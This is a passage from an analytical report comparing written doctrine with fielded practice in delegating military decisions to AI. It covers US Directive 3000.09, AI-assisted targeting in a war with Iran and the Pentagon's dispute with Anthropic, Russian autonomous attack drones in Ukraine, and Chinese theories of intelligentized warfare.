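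Officials have described the directive in different ways. In February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told The Washington Times that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Two years later a Pentagon official described the directive as keeping a human in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Only Martell's description fits the directive's text.

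The Pentagon also does not have to tell the public which autonomous weapons it approves. By early 2023 the senior review had apparently never taken place. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to require the review, or the department had waived it. These explanations would lead to opposite forecasts about delegation to AI, and outsiders can't tell which is correct. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department had still disclosed little about how it had applied the rules.

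Congress has tried to make some of this more transparent. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has required notice within 30 days of any change to the directive, a yearly report until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and, since the 2026 defence act, notice of any waiver. These reports would be far better indicators than the directive, but they go to the defence committees.

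### The rewrite and the quarrel over definitions

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders faster adoption of AI across the military and intelligence agencies. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year afterwards. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed rewrite. Gallego (2026) was worried that the revision could speed up fielding, reduce testing or limit the human judgment of commanders and operators, and asked how the department would protect American and allied troops.

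The deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. As of early December 2026, the January 2023 edition was the latest known public text, but a new version could exist without the public knowing because the law requires notice only to Congress.

The order set off an argument about what the word "autonomous" should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes extending the definition from weapons to any software agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the programs that combine sensor data and assign targets, so a definition that covers only the drone will miss that decision.

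Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued on 24 July for a more modest update to the existing definitions. Tan's most important observation is that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can act alone, and that only policy keeps them in that category. The directive allows this because it exempts weapons with no mode in which they are *intended* to act autonomously.

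The two positions are closer than they look. The CSIS definition would still exclude software that proposes targets, as long as an officer has to approve them. Lawmakers in the House of Representatives wanted to go further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that their defence bill would extend the directive to target selection and mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change".

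Tan's point is the troubling one for forecasters. If only policy sets the limit, a commander with the right permission could move from level 3 to level 5 in an afternoon, with no visible change to the equipment. An engineering limit would give analysts time to see the move coming, because it would require a new requirement, a contract and a few years.

### Attack: buying drones without saying what they will decide

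Hicks launched the Replicator programme in August 2023 to field "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable drones within two years. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) also reported that she insisted Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. Press reports put deliveries by the August 2025 deadline in the hundreds. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced the programme that autumn or winter. CSIS puts the group's first budget at $225 million and the request for fiscal year 2027 at roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much.

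Even if Replicator had met its target, that would have shown little about how far the United States delegates decisions to AI. A pilot who flies a drone by radio makes every choice, so buying a thousand such drones shows only that the military wants drones.

The reorganisations since then are limited as evidence in the same way. In early July 2026 Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems, who reports directly to top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It is to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to buy equipment and train people, and each military department will get new career fields for robotics (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will also set up its own component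 of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Under an internal Pentagon memo of 30 November, the Autonomous Warfare Command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Creating the command requires legislation, but if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes the approved mission, which is to build and sustain cheap unmanned capabilities rapidly while "winning the cost exchange", or spending less on each drone than the enemy spends to stop it. The mission includes the word "autonomous" but contains no commitment about who or what selects targets.

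Money, staff and a date are harder to fake than a speech, so these steps are strong evidence that the United States will field many more uncrewed weapons, but much weaker evidence about level 5. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed lethal autonomous weapons or was trying to. CSIS judged that no country had yet fielded a drone that could plan its route, find its target and choose how to strike entirely by itself.

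For defensive weapons, written policy followed practice. Hicks pointed out that the military had used autonomous systems "for decades", citing the Navy's Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles at short range. The directive's exemption for defending ships and bases closely describes those weapons. For offensive weapons, policy has permitted level 5 since 2012, subject to a senior review, but no public evidence shows that any weapon has completed that process. The Air Force's doubts about the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System came before the directive, so the directive can't explain them.

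### Targeting: the war on Iran

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that called for adopting the technology at wartime speed. A press release three days later included a promise to "unleash experimentation", quoted by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. Hadas Lorber of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies describes the new approach as a shift from limited use of AI to AI as a foundation of the chain of command, intelligence and planning. Lorber calls it a doctrine in *The Pentagon’s AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare* (2026), though a memo of this kind is policy.

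Within two months the United States was at war with Iran. American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in about the first week, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said this was nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), the source of these numbers, reported that AI played a critical role. American forces reportedly hit more than 13,000 targets over the whole campaign.

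An unnamed official described how one part of this worked, in an account that Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* relays second-hand:

1. Staff feed a list of possible targets into a generative AI system, which sits on top of existing intelligence and targeting data.
2. They ask it to rank the targets, taking into account such things as where aircraft are and what the mission is.
3. The system returns recommendations.
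4. People review them and take responsibility for acting on them.

That is level 2 for targeting. Cooper said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, and Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Both statements probably describe accurately who gave the orders. But CNN points out that the law sets no explicit limit on where in the process the military may use AI, beyond making commanders responsible for their decisions. An officer who approves whatever is at the top of the list without checking it therefore complies with the law as fully as one who checks.

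It is hard to know how much checking took place. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long people spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and planners will have prepared many of the first day's targets long before. The pace would still put people under pressure that would tempt them to trust the software. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) mentions a strike on a school in Minab that reportedly killed 120 children and that the Pentagon is investigating. No public evidence establishes that software proposed the school as a target.

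The January memo contributed little to this. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in imagery with machine learning, had been running since 2017, and its descendant, Palantir's Maven Smart System, was already in use in every regional command. Seven weeks was too little time to build such a system in response to a strategy document. Directive 3000.09 had no bearing on it either, because targeting software is not a weapon system.

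The Pentagon did not approve a revision of its joint targeting doctrine until April 2026, after the war had begun. It has not released the text, so the 2018 edition is the newest that outsiders can read. Bloomberg described the revision on 25 June. Wondrasek, writing on a software company's blog, retells that report and quotes a phrase about "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which the new text presents as an evolution from systems with a human in the loop. He concludes that the doctrine has already turned commanders from people who start strikes into people who monitor them. The quoted words support a weaker claim. They seem to describe a kind of system that the Pentagon expects, and the same text reportedly warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

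Still, this is the most interesting sentence in American doctrine for testing whether doctrine predicts practice. It points to level 4 for targeting, when known practice was level 2. If ordinary units work at level 4 by about 2030, and were not already doing so in secret in April 2026, the manual will have preceded practice. Based on what is public now, the text followed practice at level 2.

### Command: what the manuals contain

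American doctrine gives software no authority to command. *Mission Command* (2019), the Army's basic publication on the subject, treats command as authority that a person holds over subordinates by rank or assignment. It directs commanders to state their intent and let subordinates decide how to achieve it, which software can help them do. The Air Force addressed artificial intelligence in a separate doctrine note, which its *Recently Published Doctrine* page dates to April 2025. One would expect this caution from manuals that describe forces as they are now equipped.

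The more ambitious texts are concepts and memos. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control is the Pentagon's long-running plan to connect every sensor with every weapon across the services. Agent Network, a project in the January memo, goes further. It is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to individual strikes. The project still reads as level 2, perhaps with some level 3.

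Practice is well behind the all-domain plan. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, made Maven a formal programme with stable funding, as Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported from his memo. CSIS regards Maven as effectively the backbone of the plan, but its developers built it for intelligence and targeting. It shows commanders what is on the battlefield, and CSIS says that it does not plan missions, keep aircraft out of each other's way or direct thousands of drones. Meanwhile, each service is building its own system alongside Maven. The Army had two industry teams developing prototypes from July 2025, and in May 2026 it held what amounted to a hackathon at Fort Carson to get its contractors' systems to exchange data, a problem similar to the incompatible equipment that Soviet colonels complained about in 1968.

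In command, written policy came first, since officials announced their ambition years before any system worked. But the software that commanders adopted grew out of an imagery project and became part of the plan later.

### A supplier's limits and the government's answer

Officials can easily give assurances about human control. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked the US government to put some of these assurances in a contract, and the outcome is better evidence than the assurances.

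Hegseth's order of 9 January required suppliers to allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against the use of its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes its treatment of the company over the following weeks as unprecedented coercion. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Google's contract, by contrast, allows "any lawful government purpose", according to the Fudan researchers.

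In August a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

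Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the February decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That may be right, but the government also had a motive unrelated to autonomous weapons. No defence ministry wants a contractor to decide which lawful operations it may carry out, and a government with no plans for level 5 might have refused too. The June memorandum fits this motive because it requires contracts to bar suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval, and requires agencies to drop companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

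The Pentagon's refusal to accept a human-in-the-loop limit should therefore raise estimates of future delegation only somewhat. It does discredit officials' claim that the directive already keeps a human in the loop. If that claim were true, the Pentagon should have been expected to accept the limit. The directive contains no such limit, so the refusal is consistent with its text.

### Should Congress set a minimum?

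On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require human involvement by law. According to Liang's summary, weapons would have to allow people to supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The senior review would become law, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it could still help choose nuclear targets. The House committee's version is less detailed and would mostly require the Pentagon to revise its own directive. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate's language.

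Supporters of a legal minimum can point out that the present rule is easy to change. One presidential memorandum put the whole directive up for revision in 90 days, and a deputy secretary can waive the review for a particular weapon. The directive's central phrase has no fixed meaning, so DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for the stricter standard of meaningful human control. Secrecy adds to the problem because voters can't punish a loosening they never hear about.

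Opponents reply that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. A crew facing twenty incoming missiles, for example, can't approve each shot. A US white paper from March 2018 claimed that automated target selection could reduce civilian casualties by making strikes more accurate. CSIS argues that Russia is learning from every autonomous system it sends into Ukraine, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". CSIS proposes experimenting on American training ranges, which a statute on fielded weapons could still allow.

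The disagreement is about whether a legally required human would really be making the decision. Because of automation bias, people who were required only to press a button might often do so with little judgment. This is an argument against a badly written minimum requirement, and the Senate's text avoids the worst of the problem because it would require supervision, records and a way to stop the weapon.

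The proposed requirements would allow level 4. Read literally, they would prohibit a drone that keeps hunting after the enemy has jammed its radio, since nobody could then supervise it or take control. Yet jamming is the main reason the military wants such weapons. Any final law would have to settle this case, and an exception for broken links would remove much of the rule's effect. The office that tests weapons, whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds, would also have to check compliance.

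### Case record

- Date of the text: November 2012 and January 2023 for attack. For targeting, the public manual of 2018 and the unreleased revision of April 2026. For command, the memo of January 2026.
- Level it implied: for attack, level 4 in defence of ships and bases, and up to level 5 elsewhere if senior officials approve. For targeting, the April revision seems to anticipate level 4. For command, level 2, perhaps level 3 in places.
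- Date and level of what the state fielded: for attack, level 4 missile defence since 1980, when the Phalanx gun entered service, and no publicly confirmed offensive weapon at level 5. For targeting, level 2 on a large scale in Iran from early 2026, with Maven in use in every regional command. For command, mostly level 1.
- Verdict: late for missile defence. No prior text for targeting software at level 2, because the directive does not cover it and Maven was running before the 2018 manual appeared. Early for Replicator, which promised thousands of drones and delivered too few in time. The April revision and the January memo are not yet due, and the directive's permission for offensive weapons at level 5 forecast nothing that anyone could score.
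- Best rival explanation: for missile defence, the speed of the missiles. For targeting, the amount of data and the number of targets, together with nine years of spending on Maven. For drones, the example of Ukraine, which Hegseth himself gave as a reason for the new command. An analyst who had followed Maven's contracts since 2017 would have forecast the targeting in Iran much better than one who had studied Directive 3000.09.

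## Russia: doctrine, automated command and the war in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia kept most of its military theorists but lost much of the money and industry needed to put their theories into practice. Russian officers kept writing about automated war through the 1990s, and after 2008 the armed forces made a serious attempt to build the systems for it. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested those systems. By late 2026 Russia was probably using some drones that choose their own targets, but the software its commanders relied on did little more than share maps and calculate firing data.

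### Theory without equipment

In *Russian Views on Electronic and Information Warfare* (1996), FitzGerald found that Russian officers of the 1990s had extended Ogarkov's revolution. They argued that reconnaissance, "intelligent" command systems and electronic warfare (jamming and deceiving the enemy's electronics) now mattered more than numbers of tanks or missiles. They believed that American systems with elements of "logical deduction" had let commanders decide almost in real time in the 1991 Gulf War. They wanted machines to replace staff in assessing the situation, doing the calculations and preparing options. A person would still have to choose an option, so this was level 2 for command, the level Soviet doctrine had implied since 1963.

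Russia's first official military doctrine, which President Yeltsin approved in November 1993, directed research towards deep-strike weapons and their reconnaissance and command systems. FitzGerald thought Russia would be unable to match American technology for at least 10 to 15 years, but might eventually leap ahead in some areas because much of the technology was commercially available. Both forecasts have held up well, and she based them on the state of the economy and the world market, not on the doctrine.

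According to Riddle's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, the Russian army fought its wars for two decades without automated command systems. It started to implement network-centric warfare only in the 2010s. This approach links sensors, commanders and weapons in one network so that they all work from the same information.

### A revolution declared too soon

After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia began a reform centred on this idea. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making* (c. 2021) reports that commands still travelled on paper in the early 2000s. The reform cut the stages an order passed through from 16 to 5, and in December 2014 a National Defence Management Centre opened in Moscow to connect the leadership with its forces in real time. The study concluded that "a revolution has occurred" in military decision-making.

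*Tracing Russia's Path to Network-Centric Military Capability*, an earlier Jamestown Foundation study in the same series, contained warnings. After the exercise Kavkaz 2012, the General Staff recommended cancelling the contract for the automated command system, and the companies survived only because Dmitry Rogozin, the politician in charge of the arms industry, stepped in. Vitaly Shlykov, often described as the father of the reform, had said in 2010 that senior officers did not understand network-centric warfare very well, though he thought they understood it well enough to "light a fire under" the defence industry. Posen's list of audiences for doctrine should therefore include the defence industry.

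Jamestown reported that the next big test, the Kavkaz 2016 exercise, showed that the new technology worked. One of the systems used there was the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, which was in production by 2018. It performed poorly in combat. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* lists unreliable data links, patchy integration between units and poor resistance to jamming, much the same faults that Soviet colonels had complained about in 1968. As late as May 2021, Defense One quoted a specialist who saw the biggest improvements at the tactical and operational levels, where the system later failed.

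The Jamestown paper's optimism came from its sources. Current Russian regulations are classified, so it relied almost entirely on Russian military publications, whose writers had good reason to report progress. The paper also listed weaknesses, including trouble designing an integrated system, little authority for junior leaders and little initiative at lower levels. These weaknesses were a better guide to how Russian forces performed in 2022 than the paper's optimistic main conclusion.

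### What Russia has written about AI and human control

Outsiders can't read the texts that would bind a Russian commander most tightly, including the State Armament Programme, the ten-year plan for buying weapons. Kateryna Bondar, who also wrote the CSIS study of Russian command, reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) that President Putin ordered in June 2025 that the new programme include AI on a large scale. A draft civilian law on AI from March 2026 exempts defence and security uses, so it would not limit what the military delegates.

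Russia's defence ministry adopted a policy on AI weapons in 2022, a "concept of activities" for the armed forces in developing and using them. Russia mentioned the policy in a 2025 submission to the United Nations but gave only its title and year. As a ministry document, it presumably carries more weight inside the armed forces than public statements by Russian diplomats or generals, but its title doesn't show how far it lets them delegate decisions to AI.

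Officials said more in 2022. Vasily Yelistratov, head of the AI department the ministry had set up, said it was using experience from Ukraine to make weapons "smarter", as the state news agency TASS reported in *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022). He also told TASS (2022) that a future war would be "a war of machines", though the ministry was not giving up classical methods. In December Putin called for AI at all levels of military decision-making and said that weapons working quickly and almost automatically had proved the most efficient, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (2022). "Almost automatically" could mean level 3, 4 or 5.

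Outside specialists found a more cautious position in the ministry. CNAS's *Russian Military Debates AI Development and Use* (2023) describes a human in the loop as the guiding approach to uncrewed systems. But a version of the article published by the Azure Forum, *Russian military debates AI development and use*, adds that Russian theorists expect AI to take over creative functions traditionally reserved for people. So the ministry's stated approach in 2023 was about level 3 for attack, and its theorists expected human control to loosen.

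Russia's fullest statements on human control are its papers for the United Nations. These are not binding, and diplomats write them partly to hold off a treaty. Russia voted against the General Assembly's draft resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2024, as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) records.

In its 2024 submission, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. A drone that blows itself up on its target could well count as ordnance, in which case the definition would exclude the machines most likely to act alone.

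In the same submission, Russia calls human control an important constraint. It says a weapon's control system should let "a human operator or the upper-level control system" change its mode or switch it off, which seems to allow one machine to supervise another. It also says each state may choose its own methods of control, which need not be direct. Russia lists eight methods, including limits on target types, time and area, testing in real conditions, user training, and supervision of how the parts are scrapped. A commander who sent out a drone with no radio, but restricted where and how long it flew, could claim to have kept it under human control. Russia places responsibility on the official who assigns the mission. It rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" as having no general relation to law.

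In its latest paper, from June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) names speed as a main advantage of military AI and calls any talk of prohibitions premature. The paper still mentions "timely intervention and deactivation", but only as one of several possible methods. It omits the earlier statement that the control system should provide for intervention. The omission may not be significant, since the paper refers readers to the 2025 submission for Russia's principles. If it was deliberate, it followed a change in practice, because by then Ukrainian forces had been recovering Russian attack drones with no radio link for more than six months.

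Russia has also denied that there are any autonomous weapons to regulate. The Russian Federation (2018) dismissed the debate as speculative because no such weapons were operating, and in February 2025 it told the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that no working models existed (Russian Federation, 2025). Within months of the second statement, Ukrainian specialists were disassembling such a weapon.

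### Finding and hitting a target in Ukraine

Russian theorists still want one automated system that connects every headquarters, sensor and weapon. In their descriptions, AI would forecast an attack's rate of advance and losses, draw up alternative plans for both sides, and leave the decision to the commander, which is again level 2 for command.

Russian troops in Ukraine relied on consumer software. They planned routes and marked targets in AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, until a copy carrying spyware spread among them in early 2025. They coordinated attacks and streamed drone video on Discord, a chat service for gamers, which the Russian authorities banned in 2024. CSIS reports that the ban abruptly disrupted these networks, but that many soldiers kept using the service because they had nothing comparable.

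Software from civilian engineers did better. Its most successful product is Glaz/Groza ("Eye/Thunderstorm"), which links drone crews to artillery:

1. A drone operator sees a target, puts the crosshair on it and marks it with one click.
2. Glaz works out the coordinates from the drone's telemetry and sends them to a colleague with a tablet.
3. Groza, on the tablet, puts the target on a digital map and calculates range, direction and elevation from the firing tables for the gun.
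4. An officer passes the firing data to the crew, who shoot.
5. The drone operator moves the crosshair to where the shell landed, and Groza turns the difference into a correction.

CSIS says this cut the time from detection to impact "from hours to just a few minutes". It gives no timings of individual strikes, so the claim supports only a rough estimate. The comparison is also with voice reports and manual map-reading, which are easy to improve on. Even so, Soviet theorists had specified a few minutes for their complexes in the 1980s, and Russian gunners reached that about 40 years later with hobby drones, tablets and a program whose developer is still unknown.

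Pilot versions reached units in early 2024, and the system was fairly widespread by August 2025. It involves very little delegation, since a person finds and picks every target and an officer sends every fire mission. This makes it level 1 for targeting.

Russia had made less progress at higher levels of command. In early 2025 Russian military scholars acknowledged that the armed forces had no full-scale system for managing drones and were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine. In August the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced another attempt at a tactical network, called Svod, with field trials that autumn. CSIS could not tell whether Svod was new or a reworking of the system that had failed.

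The Russian military rates its image and signal recognition at 6 to 9 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, but its software for understanding text at 1 to 3. Commanders need the text software because they spend more than 55 percent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents. Russia can therefore automate target recognition long before it can automate the paperwork for an attack.

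An analyst can infer little from this about nuclear release. CNAS (2024) thinks Russia is likely to apply AI in the command and management of its nuclear forces. European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) documents discussion of the subject in Russian military journals. Supporting software for early warning or administration would be level 1 or 2. Given the history of Perimeter, silence about higher-level systems is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

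### What the drones decide

Drones now carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions, according to Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of the Unmanned Systems Forces. Russia created that branch only in 2025, after more than three years of drone warfare, and built it around Rubicon, a unit dating from August 2024 that had absorbed volunteer formations. The creation of the branch is not evidence of how far Russia delegates decisions to AI, since most of these drones have a pilot.

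Bondar examined several types. She used Russian documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists.

| Drone | What its software does | Level for attack | How sure the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion, a large reconnaissance and strike drone | Helps the operator interpret sensor data | Person decides | Good: Ukrainian specialists examined wrecks and found no advanced onboard computing |
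| Lancet, a loitering munition | Refines the final approach after an operator picks the target | 3 | Fair: an operator described it on television; Ukrainian specialists doubt it was at work in one much-publicised strike |
| Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone | Follows the target an operator has locked onto, even if the link breaks | 3 | Good: it comes as standard in every mass-produced version |
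| V2U, a small attack drone | Searches for targets, recognises them and chooses one | Probably 5 | Good for the missing radio, less so for the choosing |

The Molniya matters mainly because Russia uses it in large numbers. Civilian volunteers designed it in garages, out of foam and plywood, and the state then paid for mass production. Its software keeps the camera on a moving patch that stands out from the background and steers towards it, but cannot tell a tank from a tractor. This terminal autonomy spread because jamming kept cutting the pilot's link to the drone in the last seconds of an attack. The basic version reportedly cost about $300 at first, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the newer Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets.

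V2U drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-phone modems, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so they had no link to jam and could not consult an operator. The drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial AI computer, which reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely available object-detection program. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

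Some of Bondar's evidence does not fully support that conclusion. She cites an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then struck. But the V2Us of that summer still had modems, so a person may have redirected them. She also describes groups of V2Us recognising each other by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. The lack of a radio in the later examples is much stronger evidence.

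CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* judges that no country has a drone that does everything by itself. The V2U does not necessarily contradict this, because people seem to plan its mission and leave only the search and the final choice of target to the drone. Leaving those two tasks to the drone is enough for level 5 on the scale used here.

In the best-known case, on 6 July 2026, a small winged drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It crashed into a wall while trying to reach a petrol station, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) adds that the drone had no connection to its operator. Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. They found the same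 type of Nvidia computer, unencrypted and with the recognition code still readable, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026).

Readable code is about the best evidence of this kind there is, because it shows what the drone was able to look for. It is less certain that the software picked the petrol station that day, since a planner could have entered it as a destination before take-off. The investigators work for a country that is at war with Russia, wants tighter controls on the chips and has an obvious interest in the worst interpretation. Dubow's claim that this was a "first" is also doubtful if Bondar is right about 2025.

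Later reports are consistent with this but not conclusive. In October 2026 Ukraine's air force said that Russian drones were using AI to recognise targets and plan routes (Костенко, 2026, *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект*). *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, says that Russia already uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock on automatically and continue after losing contact. It separately cites Ukrainian intelligence reports that drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their own targets have appeared.

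Molfar also found signs of development that predated all of the weapons. In 2022 a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology described cameras for drones and navigation without satellites, and in the following years he was named on patents for automatically recognising military vehicles. In 2023 a drone manufacturer wrote to the defence ministry about talks with an AI team on guidance for small attack drones. The patents and the manufacturer's letters were better evidence of what was coming than the ministry's concept.

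Russia's grand announcements about autonomous weapons have fared poorly. In 2014, according to The Moscow Times (*Russia Opposes Killer Robot Ban, Media Reports*), a deputy prime minister said Russia was developing combat robots that would act independently on the battlefield. In 2021 the manufacturer Kronshtadt presented Grom, an uncrewed aircraft meant to lead a swarm of up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Three years later the company could show only a redesigned airframe. Ukrainian soldiers told CSIS they had seen no such swarm, and by August 2025 Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. Any estimate of how often bold Russian claims lead to fielded weapons should include Grom.

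### Does an authoritarian state delegate more?

Robert Work expected authoritarian governments to prefer machines because they distrust their own people. At first glance, Russia's offensive weapons fit this prediction. Russia has probably used level 5 drones in combat since 2025, while the United States has no publicly confirmed offensive weapon at that level.

The comparison is a poor test, though, because the two countries did not face similar threats. Russian units were losing drones to jamming every day, and American units were not. Jamming, not distrust of soldiers, explains why engineers took the modem out of the V2U. Haste in preparing soldiers may also have encouraged automation, since some contract soldiers reach the front after only three weeks of training, and software that flies the last stretch makes up for some of the skill they lack.

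The origin of these weapons also fits Work's theory poorly, because here an authoritarian state benefited from letting people work on their own initiative. Volunteers built the Molniya outside the official system, and Belousov has said he is fully satisfied with decentralised, "garage-level" drone production.

The prediction fails for command and targeting. Russian texts keep the decision with the commander, and in practice Russian software gives commanders less advice than American software does. In early 2026, American staffs were using generative AI to rank targets, while Russian crews were still clicking on targets one at a time.

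Russian software does reflect distrust of soldiers, though in a form that Work did not describe. In 2025 the defence ministry began building a database of drone strikes in which each video carries the pilot's personal number. Instructors can track each pilot's results, which are hard to falsify. The footage is then used to train AI models. The state is using automation to monitor its soldiers without delegating any decision to a machine.

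Central control may also help explain why Russia delegates more to AI in attack than in command. A drone that picks a truck at the end of a mission doesn't reduce the authority of the general who ordered the mission, but software that planned the operation would, as would a captain with real freedom to improvise. One country is not enough to establish this, and the state of Russian software would produce the same pattern.

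### Case record

- Date of the text: November 1993 for the first post-Soviet doctrine, 2022 for the ministry's AI concept, and 2024 to 2026 for the statements on human control.
- Level it implied: level 2 for command. For attack, about level 3 in the ministry's stated approach, with wording at the United Nations loose enough to permit level 5. No public text fixes a level for nuclear release.
- Date and level of what the state fielded: for command, mostly level 1. For targeting, level 1, with Glaz/Groza on trial from early 2024 and widespread by August 2025. For attack, level 3 in large numbers from 2024, and probably level 5 from 2025, in numbers nobody outside Russia knows.
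- Verdict: early for automated command, which Russian officers have now been describing for 60 years. A hit for drones that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen. A miss for the V2U, if the Ukrainian findings are right, because in February 2025 the official line was that no such weapon existed anywhere.
- Best rival explanation: for attack, jamming, together with cheap commercial electronics. American companies made 57 percent of the processors among the AI-related parts that Bondar traced in Russian drones. For command, the state institutes that build the systems, which are good at missiles and bad at software.

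## China: the doctrine of intelligentized warfare

Chinese officers and military scholars write a great deal about AI. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) counted 2,513 articles from 2025 that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders can't check its writing against combat as they can with Russia's. They have to rely on parades, television footage, purchasing notices and official boasts.

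### Three stages of war

Chinese theorists divide modern war into three stages. In *mechanized* warfare, which dominated most of the twentieth century, machines replace muscle, and armies compete over the range, mobility and destructive power of their tanks, ships and aircraft. In *informatized* warfare, which began to take over in the 1990s, networks connect those machines, and each side tries to collect information and deny it to the other. In *intelligentized* warfare, AI is central to fighting and command. Pollpeter and Kerrigan explain in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a study for the American research organisation CNA, that informatized systems help people do their jobs, while intelligentized systems take over some of those jobs.

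Each stage is supposed to create the need for the next. According to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) in the RAND Corporation study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, the reasoning is that once an army has many modern weapons producing vast amounts of data, it needs AI to manage the data and speed up decisions.

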